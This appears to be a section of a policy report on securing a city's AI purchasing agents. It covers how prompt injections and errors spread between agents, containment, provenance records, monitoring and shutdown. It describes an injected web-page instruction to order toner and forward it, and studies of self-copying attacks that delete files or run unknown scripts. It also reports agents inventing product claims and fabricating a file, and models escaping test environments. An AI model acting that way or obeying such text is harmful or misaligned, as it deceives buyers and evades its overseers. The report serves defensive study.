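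Lei and colleagues also tested deposits in their simulation. A seller earned $4 by delivering a high-quality product as advertised and $6 by substituting a poor one. It could back its claim with an $8 deposit, which it lost if the buyer paid $1 for a check and the claim was false. A seller caught this way lost $2 instead of earning $6. With deposits, sales of misdescribed products fell from about 46 to 14 per run, total sales rose from 357 to 462, and honest trade became more profitable. But when the researchers told sellers that they were in a price war, deposits made little difference, with 8 misdescribed sales per run compared with 10 without deposits. Each condition had only five runs, and the results varied widely.

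The simulated check always revealed the truth. A buyer can measure the height of a chair, but might need years to find out whether it is durable. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, studied a market in which the platform sees only complaints. Their selling agents, under competitive pressure, invented product features at rates of 63 to 80 percent despite an instruction to be honest. The platform then lowered each seller's reputation by:

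penalty = c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

D is the seller's complaint rate, and τ is the rate of mistaken complaints that even honest sellers receive, about 7.5 percent in the experiment. The multiplier c sets the overall severity of the penalty. The term with λ raises the penalty for sellers with a high reputation r, because buyers check those sellers' claims less carefully and complain less often when misled.

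This protected buyers by reducing dishonest sellers' sales. The sellers themselves became more honest only when each fall in a seller's score was followed by an instruction, placed in its context, to reconsider what it had been doing. A marketplace can't add such an instruction to the context of an agent that a supplier runs privately.

Reputation also works only if buyers use it. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) found that buying agents running GPT-5.1 paid attention mostly to price, so sellers often cheated and lost too little business to be deterred. Letting buyers remember each seller's record helped only slightly. The city's harness should therefore remove sellers with poor records before the model compares prices.

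### Certificates and scores in use in 2026

AIUC-1 is the most developed certification for individual agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched it in 2025 with more than 50 controls for risks such as prompt injection and unauthorised actions. Several audit firms now work with it, and Sensiba (2026) announced its full accreditation in November.

*What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, by the security specialist Lenny Zeltser, points out weaknesses in the scheme. It doesn't define "AI agent", so a vendor decides which of its products to submit. AIUC also writes the rules, runs the technical tests, approves the auditors, issues the certificates and sells insurance to certified companies. Zeltser compares this to credit rating agencies, whose customers were the companies they rated and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial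 crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would pay for lax testing through insurance claims. This does give AIUC an incentive to test strictly, but its strength depends on how much of the loss AIUC itself bears. The city should ask which model version and tools the audit covered, and request the latest quarterly results.

A well-run company could hold ISO 42001 certification and still sell an unreliable agent, but other schemes certify something different. The British standards body BSI began certifying language-model performance in October (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*). In Austria, a joint venture of the testing company TÜV Austria offers a certificate called TRUSTED AI (APA-OTS, 2026, *Vertrauenswürdige KI*). The United Nations' telecommunications agency is at an earlier stage, having announced a focus group in July on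 keeping agents identifiable and under human control (Constantin, 2026, *UN’s digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy*).

The most evidence on a working reputation system for agents comes from ERC-8004, a standard for registering and rating agents on blockchains (public shared ledgers). In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected about 173,000 registrations and 155,000 ratings from three blockchains, up to May 2026. Only 3 to 15 percent of the agents, depending on the blockchain, had a valid description that listed a service. Between 98.7 and 100 percent of ratings came without evidence of a payment or a task.

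The standard's basic summary of an agent's ratings is a plain average, and a rating can be almost any size. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero. Even if ratings were limited to 100, one more top rating would raise the typical agent's average above 90. Adding a rating costs about a quarter of a cent on Base, the cheapest of the three blockchains. The standard's designers expected other services to filter the ratings, but few such services exist.

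Xiong and colleagues flagged groups of reviewers whose accounts traced back to the same original source of money, and these groups made up 59 to 91 percent of reviewers. Strangers who withdraw money from the same exchange may also share a source, so this alone doesn't prove collusion, but the largest groups also moved from agent to agent giving similar scores with similar labels. Without the flagged ratings, 87 percent of rated agents on Base would have no rating.

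The researchers recommend using a median instead of an average, limiting each reviewer's influence, and requiring proof of a deal. The last would probably help most, because agents on Base have about four ratings each, so five fake ones would control a median and cost less than two cents.

None of this shows that a high score predicts good service. When agents were registered on more than one blockchain, their scores on different chains didn't correlate significantly, which weakens any claim that the scores measure the agent. The study didn't test whether manipulated scores led to losses. A comparison of later failures among certified and uncertified agents would be useful evidence about certificates, but the available descriptions of these schemes don't include one. AIUC's insurance claims might eventually provide it.

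Until then, the city can reduce its need to rely on either. If it pays on delivery, a dishonest seller can steal little, but the supplier bears the risk that the city won't pay. For large orders, a third party could hold the money until the chairs arrive. The city can also record each seller's score and certificates when it places an order, and check a year later whether they distinguished good suppliers from bad ones. Warning signs include a certificate for a version the supplier no longer runs, praise from reviewers who have bought nothing, and a seller that usually fills 50-euro orders but suddenly offers a bargain at 5,000 euros, payable in advance.

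## Stopping attacks and errors from spreading between components

Somebody can tamper with the web page of a supplier with an excellent record, or an agent can misread it. If one of the city's agents then acts on the wrong information, the damage may appear two components later, in a system that has never contacted the supplier's website.

### One bad order with two possible causes

Suppose the city adds a research agent that reads suppliers' websites and can ask the buying agent to restock routine goods. A dishonest employee of Corso, an approved supplier, hides a message in one of Corso's web pages. The message says that the manufacturer is discontinuing the K100 toner cartridge, which the city's printers use, and tells any agent reading the page to order 60 immediately and pass the notice to other purchasing agents.

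1. The research agent reads the page during its normal work, follows the hidden line and asks the buying agent for 60 cartridges.
2. The buying agent receives a request from another city agent, in the usual format. It finds the cartridges at Corso for 80 euros each and requests an order for 4,800 euros.
3. The finance system checks the token, the supplier, the 5,000-euro limit and the budget, and accepts the order.

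Each component looks normal on its own. The page looks ordinary to human visitors, the research agent sends restocking requests every week, and the buying agent has stayed within its limits. The finance system answered a valid request made with a valid credential, and it never received the text of the web page. The order looks suspicious only to someone who can see that the sole reason for it came from a seller.

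Shen and colleagues describe a real case of the same pattern from early 2025, in which a malicious file in a public GitHub repository redirected a developer's assistant. The assistant then used a second tool to take sensitive data out of private repositories. Isolating the tools didn't help because the assistant had permission to use both.

The same 4,800-euro order can also result from a mistake, without an attacker. In this case, Corso's page correctly lists the K10, an older cartridge, as being discontinued by the manufacturer, but the research agent writes "K100" in its message. The buying agent requests 60 K100s, and the finance system accepts the order. A filter for hidden instructions would find nothing, because the page contains none.

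### How an error gains support

An error can become more convincing as agents repeat it. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted one plausible but outdated notice about a data source in systems built with six common frameworks for connecting agents. In five of the six, every agent ended up relying on the notice. Some of these systems had agents assigned to review the others' work, but the reviewers didn't reliably stop the error from spreading.

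The paper models each colleague who repeats a claim as a separate chance to adopt it. If β is the chance that one colleague's message persuades an agent in a given round, and *k* colleagues repeat the claim, then:

chance of adopting it = 1 − (1 − β)ᵏ

In systems where agents broadcast to one another, the best fit for β, the chance that one agent's error persuades another in a single round, was 0.37. Three agents repeating the same error would therefore persuade a fourth about 75 percent of the time in one round (1 − 0.63³ ≈ 0.75). The three may all have got the claim from the same source, but to the fourth agent they appear to agree independently.

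These experiments probably overstate the effect of an ordinary mistake, because the researchers put the notice in the first agent's own instructions. When they instead sent a bare false claim as a message, it usually corrupted the final result in less than 12 percent of runs. Adding a phrase such as "per company policy" raised this to between 85 and 100 percent in five of the six frameworks. So a mistake in a city's official-looking template could spread more easily than the same mistake in a casual message.

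### Why agents on the same model can fail together

The city might ask two more agents to check the research agent's reading of each page. If each misreads 5 percent of pages independently, all three will be wrong about one page in 8,000 (0.05³). But if they run on the same model, they may all misread the same wording. In the extreme case, they always fail together, and all three are wrong about one page in 20.

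Using different models helps less than one might hope. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance if the questions offered only a few wrong answers. Even so, agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent readings.

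Models also tend to go along with one another. Reid and colleagues attribute this partly to training that makes models agreeable to users, and they recommend hiding other agents' answers from each agent until it has given its own. They also describe an incident in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

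The Village already had a mixture of models, so variety didn't prevent the failure. A check that didn't rely on a model's opinion would have been more useful. For the toner, a few lines of code could look up the K100 in the manufacturer's product list before anyone stocks up.

The marketplace has a larger version of the same problem. If 20 buyers use agents built on the same model, and all the agents misread the same page, they might order 1,200 cartridges on the same morning. Each order would look sensible to the buyer that placed it. The city can't prevent this by choosing its own models carefully, and it usually can't find out which models the other buyers use.

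### How far injections have spread in experiments

The 2024 Morris-II study, described in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), was an early demonstration of a worm spreading between AI email assistants. An email contained a prompt that made the assistant copy the prompt into its own messages, along with private details from the mailbox. The test used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. Over 20 hops from one assistant to the next, the attack's success rate stayed near 100 percent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell to 64 percent with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Both models are now long out of date, and the study showed only that such a worm was feasible.

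More recent results are mixed. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) tested whether agents could be made to reveal a secret. In a group chat, one agent revealed it, but the other two didn't repeat it. In an A2A system where a main agent coordinated several others, one prompt failed in all five attempts but succeeded in three of five when it was repeated up to 15 times in a conversation.

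Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed experiments, reported in *Mind Viruses*. They used a language model to write and repeatedly improve messages meant to persuade an agent to adopt an idea and pass it on. They first tested these messages on a team of six coding agents, one of which started with instructions to spread a cause by direct message. A harmful cause, the supremacy of AI over people, spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless causes such as whale welfare generally spread more easily.

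A second test was closer to a marketplace, where agents meet briefly. A compromised agent talked to a fresh one, and the harness then cleared the agents' conversation, so an attack could survive only in their files. The messages asked agents to do one of four things:

- create a file advertising a cryptocurrency
- secretly alter the commands that record changes to code
- delete files from a user's home directory
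- run an installation script from an unknown source

All four attacks spread on Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Haiku, which suggests a more capable model isn't always safer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused from the start and warned the other agent.

Each agent had an editable file of standing instructions that the harness loaded at the start of every session. Agents that had saved the attack in this file passed it on in 55 percent of meetings. Agents that had saved it in another file did so in 17 percent, mostly because they never brought it up again.

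Both tests began with an agent that the researchers had already compromised, so neither measured how often a web page compromises the first agent. If a page did so 1 percent of the time, and that agent compromised a second one half the time, only one attempt in 200 would reach the second agent. Many of the test agents also had no other work, and agents with tasks often forgot to pass the message on. *AgentWorm* (2026), another study of self-copying attacks, predicts slower spread and lower success per hop in real systems, where other messages compete for an agent's attention and some operators have tightened the default settings.

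### What the Moltbook figures count

Researchers can look for such attacks outside the laboratory on Moltbook, the social network for agents. Reid and colleagues cite a count of 506 injection attempts in 72 hours. The count comes from *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026), by Michael Riegler and Sushant Gautam of the Norwegian research institute Simula, who examined 19,802 posts from the end of January 2026. About 2.6 percent of the posts contained instructions aimed at the agents reading them.

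Riegler and Gautam counted posts but did not measure how many agents read or obeyed them. One account wrote 60 of the posts, 59 of them duplicates, asking readers to upvote a post and follow another account. The report nevertheless concludes that manipulation between agents is effective, and in Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, Gautam says of agents, "They do what they are told." That may be true of some agents, but a count of attempts can't show it.

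Other counts differ because they measure different things. 10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026) classified 228,684 posts and found explicitly malicious content, such as attempts to steal passwords, in 1.48 percent. Its broader category of harmful posts, which includes insults and manipulative rhetoric, made up 18.28 percent. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) reports a similar figure, 18.4 percent of 39,026 posts, but for language that could prompt another agent to act, which would include a useful instruction for fixing a bug.

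The posts are also weak evidence of what agents do unprompted. 10a Labs notes that people could post through agents' accounts, and it found a spam campaign that produced about 5,000 posts in one minute. SecurityWeek reports that the security company Wiz found an exposed key that gave read and write access to Moltbook's entire database. Moltbook's developer quickly fixed this, but until then an outsider could have rewritten a post that an agent's operator had already checked.

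Papadopoulos and colleagues searched Moltbook posts up to 18 March 2026 for messages designed to spread themselves. They found several attempts but no evidence that any had been very successful. In a local imitation of the site that they built, their method failed to produce a message that spread through posts alone. Agents were more suspicious of social media, and each repost diluted the original. They had moderate success on Gemini 3 Flash with a version that also rewrote the agent's instruction file when the agent ran an installation script.

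Moltbook is therefore good evidence that people will put instructions for agents in public text. An agent that reads the open web will probably encounter them, but we cannot calculate from these figures how often it would obey them.

### Controlling what agents read and believe

A self-copying instruction keeps spreading only if each compromised agent compromises, on average, more than one other. If an agent meets *k* fresh agents and the attack succeeds with probability *p* each time, that average is:

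R = k × p

In the *Mind Viruses* test with brief meetings, *p* was about 0.5 across both kinds of storage, so an attack would need more than two meetings per agent to keep growing. An imperfect defence can still bring R below 1. With three meetings per agent, cutting *p* from 0.5 to 0.3 would be enough. The toner attack is harder to stop this way because it only has to travel two steps.

Filtering lowers *p*. A filter can remove invisible text from a web page and flag phrases addressed to agents, which would catch the crudest version of Corso's hidden line. It needs few resources, but it can discard legitimate text, attackers can reword their instructions until the filter misses them, and it would not stop the K10 mistake.

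A written warning is even easier to add. Papadopoulos and colleagues added a paragraph to agents' standing instructions, telling them to refuse any request to both do something and pass it on to the next agent. This completely stopped the four attacks. The researchers then tested the warning on Claude Haiku 4.5 with more than 150 new messages written to defeat it, and none got past the first hop. Some protected agents persuaded compromised ones to remove the attack from their files. But the warning relies on agents recognising requests to pass something on. If Corso's employee doesn't include such a request, the research agent may still ask for the cartridges as part of its ordinary job.

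Reid and colleagues also suggest rewording messages between agents. This would interfere with attacks that depend on exact copying, as the most durable ones in *Mind Viruses* did. In the same experiments, messages that agents retold in their own words often kept spreading but lost their original content, which would defeat an attacker who wants a particular order. But each rewording needs another model call and could turn K10 into K100.

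A stronger option is to give the agent that reads untrusted text no power to act. The city could take away the research agent's right to request purchases and have it return only fixed fields, such as a product code, a price and a date. Ordinary code would discard anything else, so a hidden instruction couldn't reach the buying agent as free text. The city would lose useful details that don't fit the fields, and it would need someone or something else to decide when to restock. The research agent could also still return a false value that fits the format, such as "K100, discontinued", because of an attack or a misreading.

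Rules that track where data came from, like those of Palumbo and colleagues, deal with this better. The toner request would reach the buying agent with the label "Corso's website", and a rule could send it to a clerk because the seller's own page is the only reason for the purchase. But such rules also block some legitimate work, as happened on AgentDojo.

Xie and colleagues built a version for errors as well as attacks. Their software splits each message into claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It lets matching claims through, sends conflicting ones back to the sender, and treats the rest as uncertain. It can check every uncertain claim against outside evidence, check only those from influential agents, or just label them. In at least 89 percent of runs, the planted error did not end up in the final result. Checking every uncertain claim takes the most time and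 money, so checking only those from influential agents seems a sensible start for an office. An error that somebody has already confirmed would still get through.

*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues for similar tracking in agents' memories, because an agent can treat a stored claim as fact in a later task. In the AI Village, a label identifying the file as Sonnet's own creation, with no source, might have ended the search on the first day.

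### Limiting where a problem can go

Restricting channels lowers *k*. The city can list which agents and addresses each agent may contact and block the rest. In the coding experiment, a cause spread much less when the first agent could reach the team only through one other member. How far an error spreads also depends on where it starts. Xie and colleagues planted errors in LangGraph, a framework in which a supervisor passes messages between worker agents. An error planted in a worker reached 9.7 percent of the system, while one planted in the supervisor reached all of it. A central agent is therefore a good place for a check.

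Shared files need the same treatment as messages. The city should make its agents' standing instructions read-only for everyone except staff. If an attack then succeeded in 17 percent of meetings instead of 55, it would need about six meetings per agent to keep spreading, although an attacker would probably adapt. The drawback is that agents can't improve their own instructions, and staff have to approve every change and every new contact.

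Minimal permissions limit the damage once something has gone wrong. Corso's attack could cost at most 5,000 euros per order, and in total no more than what remained of the month's 40,000 euros, because the buying agent can't spend more. Removing the research agent's right to request purchases would have broken the chain altogether. But tighter permissions also make more work for people, and some printers will run out of toner if an employee has to start every order.

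Circuit breakers limit how quickly small actions add up, which permissions don't do. They pause an agent, or a whole market, when activity passes a set level. If each compromised agent compromised two more every hour, one would become 9 after two hours and 729 after six, so an automatic pause could take effect before people in most offices noticed anything. Stopping early also leaves less to repair. In Xie and colleagues' tests, correcting an error at the second message step left one round of contaminated work, while waiting until the sixth left 3.9 rounds.

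Reid and colleagues recommend limiting an agent's rate of actions, total resource use and number of tool calls, but acknowledge that the right limits are hard to find. A limit of ten orders an hour might stop legitimate work before the school year begins. An attacker could also trigger a marketplace's circuit breaker to halt trading, or keep an attack slow enough to stay below the limit. None of these studies measures how well circuit breakers contain an injection, so the city should treat its first thresholds as guesses and review every false alarm.

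### Testing the connected system together

Agents that pass their own tests can still fail once they are connected. In a joint red-team exercise, testers attack the combined system with its operators' agreement and trace how a problem spreads from one company to another. The city and a supplier could connect copies of their agents in a sandbox and plant a harmless instruction in a web page, such as a request to include the word "heron" in the next message. Each side would then check its logs for the word. They should repeat the exercise with an ordinary error, such as a wrong product code, because defences against planted instructions may miss it.

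As with sandbox tests of a single tool, a few failed attacks prove little. Even 60 failures in a row suggest only that the particular attack tested succeeds less than 5 percent of the time. The testers should also try repeating a failed prompt within one conversation, because this worked well in the A2A experiment.

Joint tests are expensive because both sides must provide staff, realistic data and copies of their systems. A supplier may also hesitate to show its weaknesses to a customer. The marketplace could run the sandbox and give each participant only the results for its own agents.

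For the other defences, too, the city can do part of the work alone:

| Defence | What the city can do alone | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering and warnings | Protect its own agents | The marketplace can filter messages for every participant |
| A reader that cannot act | All of it | Nothing |
| Tracking sources | Label data from the moment it enters the city's systems | Suppliers have to pass on honest labels for anything earlier |
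| Restricted channels | Choose its agents' contacts | The marketplace has to make sellers use monitored channels |
| Minimal permissions | Limit its own agents | Each supplier has to limit its own |
| Circuit breakers | Pause its own agents | Only the marketplace can see a pattern across buyers and pause them all |
| Joint tests | Simulate a supplier's agent | Suppliers have to agree, or the marketplace's terms have to require it |

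The city should begin with the measures it can take without anyone else's consent: read-only instructions, a research agent that can't request purchases, and a check of product codes against the manufacturer's list. Together they would have stopped both versions of the toner order. The marketplace's terms should then cover monitored channels, a market-wide circuit breaker and regular joint tests, because the city can't add these later on its own.

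Containment may be failing if the same unusual phrase turns up in messages from unrelated agents, if an agent's standing instructions change when no employee has edited them, or if several buyers suddenly want the same obscure product. Another sign is a group of agents all citing one another for a claim when none can produce an outside source.

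## Keeping records, investigating incidents and shutting agents off

When 60 unwanted toner cartridges arrive at the city's loading dock, the finance system's log shows an approved supplier, a valid token and an order below the limit. To find out whether Corso's hidden message or a misread K10 led to the order, someone has to trace the order back through the buying agent and the research agent to a web page. This is possible only if the city kept the right records at the time.

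### What a provenance record has to hold

A provenance record links an action back through tool calls, decisions and delegations to the person who authorised it. Beheshti and colleagues want agents to keep these links as a graph. For the order of 40 office chairs, one entry might look like this:

```
entry:       7
caused by:   6 (quote received from Birk)
task:        40 office chairs for the library
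delegation:  head of purchasing to buying agent, up to 5,000 euros
versions:    buying agent 3.2, model release of 4 November
tool call:   create order, Birk, 4,400 euros, delivery included
policy:      purchasing-limits 7, allowed
approval:    none required
result:      order 20931
```

If a clerk had approved the order, the entry would name the clerk and include a copy of what the approval screen showed. Without that copy, nobody could tell later whether the clerk was careless or the screen left something out.

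Beheshti and colleagues also want the record to cover the agent's reasoning. An investigator can get ideas from that text, but a model may write a plausible explanation that has little to do with why it made a choice. Reid and colleagues warn that agents' messages to one another could drift beyond what people can read, and that some oversight techniques depend on properties of current models that may not last. The city should store the reasoning but base its conclusions on the inputs, tool calls and policy decisions.

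### A disputed delivery charge

Suppose Birk quotes 4,400 euros for the chairs with delivery included, then sends an invoice for 4,780. The complete record has nine entries:

| Entry | Kept by | What happened | Caused by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | City | A librarian asks for 40 chairs, and the head of purchasing authorises the task | |
| 2 | City | The buying agent asks Birk for a price with delivery | 1 |
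| 3 | Birk | The selling agent reads October's price list, which offers free delivery | 2 |
| 4 | Birk | Birk's policy engine allows the offer | 3 |
| 5 | Birk | The selling agent quotes 4,400 euros with delivery | 4 |
| 6 | City | The buying agent receives that quote | 5 |
| 7 | City | The city's policy engine allows the order, and the finance system places it | 6 |
| 8 | Birk | The billing service uses November's price list and adds 380 euros | 7 |
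| 9 | City | The finance system receives an invoice for 4,780 euros | 8 |

Anyone who reads all nine can see that Birk's two programs used different price lists. Now remove entries 3, 4, 5 and 8. The city can still show who authorised the purchase, what its agent asked for and why its own policy allowed the order. It can no longer answer these questions:

- Did Birk really send that quote? The city has only its own copy, which Birk can dispute.
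- Was the selling agent allowed to offer free delivery?
- Why did the price rise? An outdated list, an employee's correction and a deliberate overcharge would all produce the same invoice.
- Which other customers received the same offer?

### What existing tracing standards cover

Engineers already trace requests through ordinary services. Trace Context, a W3C standard, puts an identifier in each request so that every service handling the request can log the same identifier. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, provides a common format for recording the steps in handling a request. The table compares both with PROV, W3C's model for recording where data came from.

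| Standard | What it records | What an agent's record also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Trace Context | Which request and which earlier step led to a call | The task and the authority behind it |
| OpenTelemetry | Timing, errors, calls to models and tools | Terms of delegation, policy versions, approvals |
| PROV | What data an action used and who acted for whom | A way to collect these facts and prove them |

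The city could use Trace Context's identifiers, add its own fields to OpenTelemetry's format, and translate the resulting records into PROV for investigators. The IETF's work on tracing delegation is at too early a stage to replace this approach.

Some common tracing practices don't suit purchases. Operators of busy services often keep only a sample of traces, which is enough to find a slow component. If the city kept 1 percent, it would have no trace for about 99 of every 100 disputed orders. Traces also tend to end when a service replies, but a purchase may continue until an invoice arrives weeks later, so both the order and the invoice have to include the identifier.

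A trace shows which steps came before an action, but an agent's choice may depend on a note it saved a month earlier. The record therefore needs to identify everything in the model's context when the agent chose the action, including text from memory.

### Joining logs from separate organisations

The city knows the purchase as order 20931, and Birk may know it as quote Q-5512. Nothing connects the two numbers unless somebody records both. Trace Context allows a company to discard an incoming identifier and start a new trace. This is a sensible precaution against misleading identifiers from outsiders, but it breaks the original trace at the company's boundary.

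Matching log entries by time is unreliable. If Birk receives 600 requests an hour and the two clocks may differ by up to 30 seconds in either direction, the city's request could match about ten entries in Birk's log. An A2A task gives two agents a shared identifier, but only for the exchange between them.

The cheapest remedy is a shared identifier, which the marketplace would issue for each purchase and require on every message, order and invoice. Birk's staff could then find the relevant entries in seconds. The identifier wouldn't prove that the entries were true, because Birk can edit its own log.

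Signed receipts make it harder for either side to change its account of what happened. Birk would sign each quote it sends, and the city's harness would return a signed fingerprint of what it received. Each side would then have the other's signature, even if the other deleted its log. The receipts would settle whether Birk offered free delivery but not why, because they cover only what passes between the two companies.

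A common log kept by the marketplace could establish the order of events and reveal problems that affect many buyers. It would also give the operator a detailed record of every participant's business. To limit this, participants could send the log only cryptographic fingerprints of their private entries. In a dispute, Birk would show the original entries to an examiner, who would check that they matched the fingerprints. Birk could still refuse to show them, or could have recorded false information from the start.

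Fingerprints of short, predictable text also need a random secret mixed in. A price below 10,000 euros, counted in cents, has only a million possible values, so a computer could try them all almost immediately.

For the city, shared identifiers on everything and signed receipts for quotes and orders would settle most disputes. A common log is worth the extra work mainly where the marketplace needs to investigate faults that involve many traders.

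### Storage, trade secrets and privacy

Storage is a minor cost for an office. If each order takes 20 model calls with 200 kilobytes of text each, 200 orders a month produce 800 megabytes, or about 10 gigabytes a year. A marketplace with 10 million runs of that size each month would collect 40 terabytes a month. It could avoid most of that by storing only the new text from each call, since every call repeats much of the one before.

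Trade secrets are a harder problem. Birk's log might contain the lowest price its agent could accept, which the city could use in its next negotiation. A neutral examiner could read the log and answer only the disputed question. Before any dispute begins, the marketplace's terms should name the examiner and set a deadline for handing over records, because one side may gain from delay once a dispute has started.

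Tracing also adds to the privacy risk that Flanagan describes, because services could use the identifiers to link a person's purchases to each other. Using a new identifier for every purchase, with no connection to the librarian, reduces that risk. The city could also keep the short entries for as long as anyone can dispute an invoice, delete the full text after a few months, and suspend deletion as soon as somebody reports a problem.

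### Who watches the agents

Monitoring has proved weak even at the companies that build the most capable models. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed cases over the summer in which their models escaped test environments and hacked real organisations. Many of the companies' researchers thought that hundreds or thousands of similar escapes might have occurred. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation organisation METR, told Congress that these companies had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems for monitoring because there was too much data for people to read.

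The agencies' guidance warns against relying on AI monitors alone, but Reid and colleagues note that human oversight can saturate when events move faster than people can intervene. Even in the purchasing office, with 200 orders a month and 20 steps in each, a clerk would have to read 4,000 steps. At 30 seconds a step, that is about 33 hours of dull work, and the clerk would probably stop paying attention well before the end.

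The city could use ordinary code to flag definite breaches and a second model to flag unusual runs, then have a person read all the flagged runs plus 20 chosen at random. The random runs matter because the two automatic checks may miss the same faults. If 10 of the month's 200 runs had a fault that neither check detected, the random 20 would include at least one of them about 66 percent of the time.

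Whoever reviews these runs should have the authority to pause an agent without first asking a manager. Agents must not be able to edit the logs, or a compromised one could delete the evidence.

### From detection to readmission

FMF, an association of frontier model developers, separates incident response from incident reporting. Response happens in real time and can involve everyone affected. Reporting is a formal notice to an authority afterwards and has its own legal deadlines.

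Much of the response depends on work done beforehand. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that serves US intelligence agencies, points out that finding the cause of an AI system's failure can take weeks. It wants every system to have a short-term containment plan, written before deployment, for what to do with it in the meantime. Saul (2026), who leads Amazon Web Services' customer incident response team, advises organisations to list all the accounts, keys and delegation tokens their AI systems use, map where data flows, and decide in advance what they can isolate without stopping essential work.

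For the toner order, the city's procedure might run like this:

1. Detect the problem. A clerk questions the cartridges at 9:50 on a Tuesday and opens an incident, which suspends the deletion of logs.
2. Pause the agents involved. Staff save the agents' files and current context first if they can do so within seconds, because restarting an agent may erase them. They also look for scheduled jobs and notes that could restart the activity.
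3. Revoke credentials. The city withdraws the buying agent's standing grant before cancelling individual tokens. In the opposite order, the agent could simply request new ones.
4. Notify partners. The marketplace and Corso receive the purchase identifiers, the period affected and a request to hold shipments.
5. Reverse what can be reversed. Staff use the provenance record to select the orders that relied on Corso's page. Cancelling everything from that week would also cancel the library's chairs.
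6. Investigate. Staff replay the page to a copy of the research agent in a sandbox, many times, because a few clean replays prove little.
7. Readmit the agents. They return with new credentials, clean instruction files and a limit of perhaps 500 euros an order for the first week.

Pausing too much also disrupts work. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns that organisations may suspend whole systems unnecessarily when they can't see how far an incident has spread. If the record shows that only the research agent read Corso's page, the service that reorders printer paper can keep running.

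The fourth step requires a contract. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recommends that purchasing contracts require vendors to report security incidents within a period the customer sets. The city would want this duty to apply in both directions, since Corso may need to warn the city that somebody has tampered with its website.

A named person who has been told the risks should decide whether to restart. The US guidance recommends involving senior executives in such decisions at AI companies. In the city's case, the head of purchasing would suffice.

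### What keeps running after the model stops

Once an ordinary service has accepted an agent's request, it can finish the job without the model. A token can also remain usable until it expires, even if the agent has stopped. When the city pauses its buying agent at 10:00, several things may therefore still be active:

| Still active | Who can stop it | How |
|---|---|---|
| A token valid until 10:04 | The city | Tell the finance system to refuse it |
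| An order in Corso's warehouse | Corso | Cancel it before the goods leave |
| A quote that a selling agent is preparing | The supplier | Accept the city's request to cancel the A2A task |
| A monthly service plan for a printer | The printer's supplier | End it under the contract |
| A payment due to go out tonight | The city, and later its bank | Remove it before the bank's deadline |
| A maximum price that the agent has revealed | Nobody | |

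A cooling-off period would help with the second row. If the marketplace's terms let buyers cancel any order placed by an agent within two hours, most mistakes caught quickly would cost nothing. But suppliers would ship later, and some buyers would use the two hours to look for a better price.

### Thirty-five seconds inside one company

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job. The system covers the company's research infrastructure, including training, evaluation and data processing. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how a job is stopped. A monitoring model examines another model's reasoning and actions. If it finds a serious problem, it sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests model output, the software that runs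 the model finds that the job no longer has permission and refuses the request.

The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, which temporarily stores earlier permission checks. OpenAI is working to shorten the delay. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers. OpenAI's public services use a separate arrangement.

The design works because every job has to keep requesting its next output from one company's software. The city has no such control over a selling agent, which may run on a model that neither the city nor the marketplace can switch off. The 35 seconds are also counted only from the decision to intervene. If an agent places a bad order every ten minutes and nobody notices for three hours, it places about 18 bad orders before the 35 seconds begin.

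Nobody appears to have published a comparable figure for revocation across several companies, though the technical parts exist. OAuth has a standard request for cancelling a token at the server that issued it, and an OpenID Foundation standard lets one company notify another that a session or credential is no longer valid. But a service that checks tokens by itself can't detect a cancellation unless it queries the server or receives a notice.

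Short expiry times limit the damage when a notice fails to arrive. If partner *i* acts on a notice after *nᵢ* minutes, and the token it accepts expires after *eᵢ* minutes, the last partner stops accepting the agent's credentials after:

T = max over all partners of min(nᵢ, eᵢ)

| Partner | Acts on the notice after | Token expires after | Stops accepting after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace | 1 minute | 5 minutes | 1 minute |
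| Small supplier | 1 day | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Payment provider | 2 hours | 30 days | 2 hours |

Shutting off the whole group takes as long as shutting off access to the payment provider, so the city would gain most by shortening the lifetime of that provider's token. The formula covers new uses of credentials, not orders that partners have already accepted.

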